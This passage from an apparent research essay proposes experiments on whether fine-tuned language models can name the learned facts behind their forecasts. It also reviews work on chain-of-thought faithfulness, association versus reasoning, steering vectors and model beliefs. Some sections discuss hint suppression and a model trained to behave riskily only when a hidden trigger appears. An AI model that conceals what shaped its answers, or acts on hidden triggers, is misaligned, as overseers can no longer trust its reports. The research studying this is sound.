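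Repetition alone did not help the model name the source of its own answers. In a separate test on the invented documents, training on them for longer raised its success rate at naming a document from 27% to 75% when it was given the full text. But when it had to name the document behind its own answer, the rate fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With the added texts, that rate reached 54.2%.

Both groups of researchers checked whether the cited document supported the answer, but not whether it had influenced the answer. The difference hardly matters for a fact that occurs in one document, such as an invented person's employer, because the model couldn't have learned it anywhere else. It matters a great deal for a forecast, because a document about the kingdom's pact supports a lower probability of war even if the model ignored the pact. Synthetic document fine-tuning can also repeat a fact across thousands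 of documents. If thousands mention the fleet, removing any one of them will probably change nothing, although removing the fact from all of them might change the forecast a lot. In the kingdoms experiment, it therefore makes more sense to ask the model for facts than for documents.

### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the kingdoms experiment or a close equivalent, in which a model names the learned facts behind its probability estimate and researchers use retraining to test whether it named the right ones. The table compares the proposed experiment with the closest published work.

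| Experiment | Source of the influence | How researchers tested for influence | What the model had to name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | Cue in the prompt | Asked again without the cue | The cue |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Weights learned from example choices | Estimated the weights from new choices | A number for each attribute |
| Huang and colleagues | Facts learned from documents | Did not test for it | The title of a supporting document |
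| Kingdoms experiment | Facts learned from documents | Would retrain without the fact | The fact itself |

Plunkett and colleagues came closest to testing this, since their models reported influences that came from training and the researchers measured those influences independently. But the prompt listed each option's attributes, so the models only had to report how much weight they gave each one. A model asked about the kingdom would not see the fleet or the pact in its prompt, so it would have to recall the facts and then identify which ones had influenced its answer.

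### Scoring a list of facts

To score a model's list, the experimenter must first find out which facts influenced its forecast by comparing a group of models that learned a fact with a group that didn't. The second group's training data must leave the fact out without teaching its opposite. For example, a model should give a probability of 0.11 if it has learned nothing about a fleet, but 0.06 if it has learned that the kingdom has no fleet, because the lack of a fleet is evidence of peace.

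The size of each group depends on how much identically trained models differ. Suppose their forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.05, and each group has five models. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

0.05 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.03

Leaving out the pact should raise a good reasoner's probability from 0.33 to 0.50, a shift of more than five standard errors, which is easy to detect. A shift of 0.03 could be chance. With 12 facts to test, the experimenter would need 65 fine-tuning runs, five with all the facts and five without each fact. It might take fewer runs to leave out a random half of the facts in each run and estimate all the effects at once by regression on the log odds.

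Removing one fact at a time can also miss a fact's influence on the forecast. If the documents mention both a fleet and a busy naval shipyard, the model may infer the fleet from the shipyard, in which case its forecast won't change when only mentions of the fleet are removed from the training data. The experimenter should also remove such facts together.

The measures that Chua and Evans used for cues also work for a list. Suppose retraining shows that the base rate, the fleet and the pact all influence the forecast, and the model lists the base rate, the fleet and the colour of the kingdom's flag. Then

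recall = influential facts listed / all influential facts = 2/3

precision = influential facts listed / all facts listed = 2/3

These scores mean little unless the training documents also contain facts that are irrelevant to the answer. If the model had learned only the base rate, the fleet and the pact, it could score 100% on both measures by listing everything it remembers about the kingdom. With nine irrelevant facts added, the same strategy would still give 100% recall but only 25% precision. A model that listed three of the 12 facts at random would average 25% on both.

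The irrelevant facts should be as easy to recall as the others, so they need to appear in about as many documents. If the fleet appears in 2,000 documents and the flag in ten, a model may leave out the flag only because it can't recall it. Retraining should also confirm that the irrelevant facts are irrelevant to the model, since it might associate a red flag with war.

A model could also produce a good list from common sense alone, without knowing what influenced its forecast, because a fleet is a more obvious reason for war than a flag. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by using random weights. The experimenter can do something similar by training a second model on another invented world, where 60% of warring kingdoms and 15% of peaceful ones have a green flag, while fleets are equally common in both groups. If the second model's forecast depends on the flag but its list still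 names the fleet, the list reflects general ideas about war.

A list also doesn't show how strongly each fact influenced the answer, so the experimenter could ask for weights as well and compare them with the changes in log odds after retraining. In the original world, the correct weights are ln 4 = 1.39 for the fleet, ln 0.5 = −0.69 for the pact and zero for the flag, so a good report would give the fleet twice as much weight as the pact, with the opposite sign.

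### What silence means

If a model does not name a fact that retraining shows affected its answer, such as the sinister city names, it may be concealing the influence or have no access to it.

When a prompt contains a hint, the chain of thought can sometimes show that the model had the hint available when it wrote its answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the responses influenced by a hint mentioned it in the model's thinking, but only 28.6% mentioned it in the final answer. Young calls this difference suppression, but that seems too strong, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and replying with a single letter follows that instruction. It would be stronger evidence of concealment if a model relied on a hint in its thinking and then denied doing so when a user asked.

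A chain of thought that doesn't mention the cue is harder to interpret. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is reasonable if faithful means that the stated reasons contributed to the answer, but not if it means that the explanation includes everything that mattered. The kingdoms proposal uses the stricter meaning.

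Chua and Evans found some evidence that models fail to mention a cue partly out of habit. Telling ordinary models to include all relevant factors made no significant difference, perhaps because they couldn't identify the cue's influence. But a version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's chains of thought acknowledged the professor's opinion 48% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the original model. The original model probably lacked the habit of discussing such evidence in writing. The fine-tuned model may also have used the cue differently, by weighing the professor's opinion in its text, in which case the acknowledgement was part of the reasoning.

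A model that relies on learned facts has more ways to fail to identify what caused its answer. One is the reversal curse, which Chua and Evans mention as a possible obstacle to naming the features that trigger a behaviour. Training may link the name "Deathville" to danger, but to explain a forecast of war the model must get from the danger back to the name. Some reasoning may also happen during training, as Evans's primer notes, so the model may base its forecast on only a general impression of the kingdom.

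The experimenter can test whether the model has access to what influenced its answer by training it to report influences, as Plunkett and colleagues did. The experimenter would fine-tune the model on correct lists of influences for other invented kingdoms and then ask about this one. The information was available but unused if the model now names the cities and a model whose forecast doesn't depend on the names leaves them out. If the trained model still omits the cities, lack of access becomes more likely, although different training might have worked.

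Another test compares the model with an outside observer. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and others trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and found that they did better than other models trained on the same data. Plunkett and colleagues object that a model could do this by silently working out its response and reporting part of it, without knowing what caused the response. That shortcut would help less if the experimenter asked how the forecast would differ had the model learned ordinary city names, because the model can't simply run a version of itself with different training. If the model predicted the change better than another model that knew the same facts and had seen the first model's past forecasts, it would probably have some access to how the names influenced its forecast.

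A model can probably identify the influence of facts that it has to write down before combining them, such as the harvest rates, more easily than the influence of sinister names, which can affect a forecast without any written step. It might therefore list its harvest statistics accurately but leave out the name Deathville, without concealing anything.

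## Does a right answer show reasoning or only association?

A model might give the right forecast, and even name the right facts, without having reasoned from them. Suppose it has learned about harvests, food shortages and war from separate documents, and gives a higher chance of war after a failed harvest. It may have recalled the rates and combined them when asked, or combined them during training and stored the result. Or it may merely associate failed harvests with war, because the documents mention shortages alongside both. Evans counts combining facts at either time as out-of-context reasoning, but mere association wouldn't qualify.

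### What each explanation predicts

If a model combines facts when it answers, long chains of facts should be harder than short ones, and extra room to compute should help. The results on Greenblatt's questions about Nobel Prizes and atomic numbers fit this pattern. Changing a premise should also change the conclusion. If further training lowers the share of failed harvests that lead to shortages from 90% to 50%, the model's forecast probability of war should fall from 0.73 to 0.45, even if the new texts never mention war.

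A conclusion stored during training should be as easy to recall as any other fact, however many premises it took to reach. It should also outlast those premises, so a model that had stored 0.73 would still answer 0.73 after the further training. But training mainly favours conclusions that help the model predict its training texts. Knowing a coin's bias helps the model predict the next flip, while working out how harvests and war are related doesn't help if no document mentions them together.

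If a model has learned only associations, it links things that occur together or near the same other things, regardless of how they are related. The models that gave "Copperton" almost the same probability after "is" and "is not" had learned links of this kind. We would expect a model with only such links to reach unwarranted conclusions about as readily as warranted ones, and to have trouble with a fact that is evidence in one situation but not in another.

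In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues taught models relations between new symbols, such as a < b and b < c, and tested relations that the training had left out, such as a < c. They trained only the symbols' embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token when it enters the network, so any general ability to use "less than" had to come from the model's original training. A right answer still doesn't fully separate reasoning from association. Training could arrange the embeddings of a, b and c in order along a line, and the model could then use their positions to answer that a < c, without combining the two relations it was taught.

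### Sound and unsound conclusions from the same training

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that a single mechanism, the association of concepts, may produce both correct and false conclusions. They invented 100 people in five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared two traits, such as living in Paris and speaking French. The training texts gave the first trait for all 100 people but the second for only four people in each group, and the models had to supply the second trait for the other 80.

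One version paired each city with its own language. The others used arbitrary pairs, so people in Paris might all speak Japanese, or people born in Brazil might all program in Assembly. The table shows the average rank of the right answer among ten candidates, made up of the five first traits and the five second traits. An average rank of 0 means the model always put the right answer first.

| Model | City, own language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, disliked colour | Sport, music |
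|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Ranking the ten candidates at random would give an average rank of 4.5. A model that had learned only that the answer must be a colour, for example, would average 2. Seventeen of the 20 scores for arbitrary pairs are below 2, and ten are below 1, so the models usually learned something about the pairs from four examples each, though not always much. The scores are also best cases, because the researchers tried six learning rates for each model and kind of pair and reported the best test result.

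A second experiment used 500 names of real people and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. Half of the people appeared in training with both traits. The average ranks ranged from 0.68 for Gemma to 3.30 for Qwen, compared with 4.5 for guessing among the ten sports. Llama's average of 2.29 varied so much between runs that it is weak evidence.

Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary conclusions hallucinations, which seems too harsh. If all four Parisians whose programming language the model knows use Java, it is reasonable to guess that a fifth does too. The counting rule from the Wikidata world would give Java a probability of (1 + 4) / (5 + 4), or 0.56, and each of the other four languages 0.11. A pattern can support a prediction without being causal, as when a falling barometer predicts a storm. The model would be wrong to become nearly certain, but ranks can't show whether it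 has, because Java comes first whether the model gives it 0.56 or 0.99.

The models may also have scored almost perfectly on real languages because they had already learned that Parisians usually speak French. A model could combine this with the new fact that Raul lives in Paris, without using the four examples, much as Llama did with Nadia Hassan-Virtanen and Scala. So although the experiment shows that models easily form unwarranted links, it doesn't prove that the same mechanism produced the sound conclusions.

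### How a small network fills in a missing fact

Huang and colleagues also explained the effect mathematically in a network with a single attention layer. The network receives a name and a relation, such as "Raul" and "speaks", and gives every possible answer a score:

score of an answer = its entry for the name + its entry for the relation

The entries form one large table of weights. The researchers trained two versions of the network. One learned this table directly, and the other learned two tables whose product is the large one. Both versions can represent the same scores. The test used 80 names in groups of four, and the training data gave both traits for only one person per group. Both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the version with two tables could supply the missing traits.

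As with the reversal curse, training tends towards the smallest weights that fit the data, but "smallest" means something different in each of the two versions. Directly training one table minimises its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The data doesn't determine the entries that link Raul to a language, so minimising the norm makes them all equal, and the network can do no better than chance.

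Training two tables minimises the nuclear norm of their product. The nuclear norm is the sum of the product's singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns in the product, so the norm tends to be low when many columns repeat the same pattern. A simplified example is a table with two people and one unknown entry, x.

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

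The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest when x is 0. For x up to 1, the nuclear norm is √(4 + (1 − x)²). It falls from 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, then rises. Minimizing the nuclear norm therefore gives Raul the same entry for French as Alice, although there has been no text about what he speaks.

In the full problem, training makes every right answer lead the alternatives by at least 1 point. Huang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the missing trait then leads by at least

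√(people with both traits / people with only the first trait)

or by 1, if that is smaller. With four people and 16 people, as in the experiment on larger models, the lead is at least 0.5. It is above zero as long as one person in each group has both traits, which fits the finding that a few examples are enough. The calculation is the same whether or not one trait causes the other.

The proof covers a network far simpler than a language model, and it assumes that the network always gives the same attention to the name and the relation. It also assumes that the pattern has no exceptions. If only 80% of Parisians in the data spoke French, a good reasoner would put the probability that Raul speaks French at about 80%, and the proof doesn't show whether a network trained this way would do so.

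### A constant push in one direction

Some successes may depend on an even simpler change. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues compared what fine-tuning a single layer of Gemma 3 12B added to the model's internal activity at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the additions lay along the same line. Fine-tuning had added something close to a constant steering vector, like the one that changed both a model's gambles and its description of itself.

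To test this, the researchers removed the fine-tuning and added only the vector. Vectors extracted from the fine-tuned layer reproduced part of the effect, though less reliably. Vectors trained directly matched or beat fine-tuning on three tasks: choosing between risky and safe options, identifying coded cities and describing unknown functions.

For cities and functions, they added the trained vector only where the code name appeared, so it works like a definition. Wherever "City 50337" appears, the vector pushes the model's activity towards what it had already learned about Paris, and the model can then answer a question about local food by ordinary recall. The model must have inferred from the distances during training that the city was Paris. This supports the view that it stored its conclusion in the city task. It also goes beyond word association, since the training texts gave the model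 distances and directions to work from.

In a fourth task, the model learned to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Neither fine-tuning nor a steering vector enabled it to report that it had such a trigger, so the task can't show whether a constant vector could explain that kind of self-report. But a constant vector did make the model's choices depend on the trigger. It probably did so by changing which earlier tokens the model attended to, because the trigger stopped working when the researchers restored, in every layer, the original attention queries (the numbers used to select earlier tokens).

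A constant vector can thus trigger processing that varies. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors with rewards and recovered much of the improvement from full training for reasoning. One vector, in the last layer, mostly made a model more likely to begin its answer with words such as "To" and "Step", but the reasoning that followed could still be elaborate.

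Wang and colleagues left out the coins task, hidden variables, and questions that combine two newly learned facts. In the kingdoms experiment, a vector that made the kingdom seem dangerous could raise the forecast of war, and names like Deathville might do no more than that. It's harder to see how one constant vector could multiply the odds of war by four for a fleet and halve them for a pact, unless the rest of the network weighed the evidence.

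### How far learned preferences spread

If training strengthens every association that a text suggests, the effects should spread in predictable directions. Owen Terry tested this in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. He trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 short examples to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another copy on 98 examples to name teams from coastal states. He expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

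Terry asked each model to rate its agreement with nine political positions from 0 to 9 and recorded the probability of each rating. The original model gave one rating a probability above 95% on eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread probability more widely across the ratings. Their typical answers moved by several points on some questions, but in similar ways. Both models' answers supported gun rights more than the original model's did, and they also supported abortion.

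Terry suggests that the training may only have taught the models to express opinions, since the original model tends to respond that it has none. The fine-tuned models may also have become less coherent. When he prompted them to explain their more extreme ratings, some answers contradicted the rating and others were nonsense, especially from the coastal model. The study had only one model of each kind, and different training settings might have produced the expected split.

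The result doesn't refute association, but it shows that a plausible link between two topics is a poor predictor of what fine-tuning will change. The Southern and coastal models both moved toward supporting gun rights, so the South probably didn't cause the shift. Someone who had compared only the Southern model with the original might have attributed the shift to Southern politics. The kingdoms experiment avoids this mistake by comparing two fine-tuned models.

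### A question that association should get wrong

A stricter test needs a case in which following the links leads to the wrong probability. Suppose that documents about another invented world teach these rules:

- In any given year, 20% of kingdoms are at war and 20% suffer a famine, independently of each other.
- War always empties the royal granary, and so does famine.
- Nothing else empties it.

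The chance that a granary is empty is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. War always empties it, so

p(war given an empty granary) = 0.20 / 0.36 = 0.56

If the model then learns that the kingdom has a famine, the right answer falls back to 0.20. The famine would have emptied the granary anyway, so the empty granary is no longer evidence of war. Statisticians call this explaining away.

A model that follows associations should instead raise the probability of war when it learns of a famine, because it links famine with empty granaries and empty granaries with war. Even a model that weighs each fact correctly on its own would fail if it multiplied the weights. An empty granary multiplies the odds of war by 1 / 0.2 = 5, and a famine multiplies them by 1, because famine and war are independent. With prior odds of 0.25, the result is 0.25 × 5 × 1 = 1.25, or a probability of 0.56. Multiplying worked for the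 fleet and the pact because they were independent given war or peace, but famine and an empty granary are not.

| What the question mentions | Correct answer | Weighing each fact separately | Following links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| An empty granary | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| A famine | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| An empty granary and a famine | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.56 or more |
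| An empty granary and no famine | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 or less |

An experimenter should ask all five questions, because a model that always answers 0.20 would get three of them right. Another question should mention an empty granary and a flood, which never affects granaries in this world. The right answer is still 0.56, and a lower answer would suggest that the model lowers its forecast whenever a question mentions a second event.

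The documents have to state the rules without describing individual kingdoms. Otherwise, a model could learn from the descriptions that 20% of kingdoms with both a famine and an empty granary are at war, and repeat that rate. The model's knowledge of real history could also affect its answer, because wars often bring famine. Replacing "war" and "famine" with nonsense words would reduce this problem.

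Passing the test would be good evidence against simple association, but the model could still have stored the answers during training. To check this, the experimenter could train it further on documents that raise the share of kingdoms at war to 40% and don't mention granaries, and would then need to confirm that it had learned the new rate. A model that combines the rules when it answers should now give 0.40 / 0.52 = 0.77 for an empty granary, and 0.40 if the prompt adds that there is a famine. A model that stored its conclusions would probably keep answering 0.56 and 0.20.

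### What latent knowledge means

Latent knowledge is information that a model has but may not state. An experimenter can look for it in the model's answers to related questions, its direct statements or its internal activity, and these methods may give different results. The model that had learned the function 1.75x could predict most of the function's outputs but gave wrong definitions such as 2x. In the flight experiment, probes found information about a user's preferences that the model trained on correct answers wasn't fully using.

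A probe can also appear to detect a model's knowledge when it is detecting something else. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones more than 80% of the time when the sentences contained no negations. On negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned some feature that usually accompanies truth in sentences without negations.

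If a probe can identify which invented kingdoms have fleets, the model's activations contain this information, but the forecast of war may not depend on it. Likewise, the forecast may not depend on a fact even if the model can output it when prompted.

### Are such states beliefs?

Some critics argue that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth in some matters because it was useful, and a model might similarly track the truth because that helps it predict text. They propose four conditions that an internal state should meet, at least to some degree, to count as belief-like:

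- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it is consistent across rewordings and logical combinations, and roughly obeys the rules of probability.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: it helps determine the model's output.

The accuracy condition is awkward to apply to models trained on invented facts, because a model that has learned them well will have false beliefs about the world. The researchers suggest that it may be better to ask whether such a model's beliefs are reasonable given the synthetic data it was trained on. The granary questions would test coherence in this sense, and a model can't pass them by giving the same answer to every question.

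Another argument for speaking of beliefs is that it helps predict what a model will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings, including the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They then tried to explain all the answers about a case with a single number, the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, predictions based on this number put pairs of answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability from such a model captured over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were much less consistent, and often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was presented as a bet.

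The opposing argument is that this may not amount to belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, but points out that even minds that have beliefs also have representations that aren't beliefs. A person can imagine a war without expecting one. Likewise, a model can name the capital of France because it stores the information, as an atlas does. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

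In practice, a model can be said to hold a belief about an invented kingdom if that description correctly predicts answers nobody has tested yet. Correct responses to famines, floods and bets would be good grounds for calling a state a belief, whatever the model's inner states are like. The experimenter would still have to say where the belief is. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each chain of thought. About half of the variation in their answers to the same case depended on which chain preceded them. A single forecast made after a chain of thought may therefore partly reflect a belief the model formed while writing, so an experimenter who wants to know what fine-tuning left in the weights should average over many chains.
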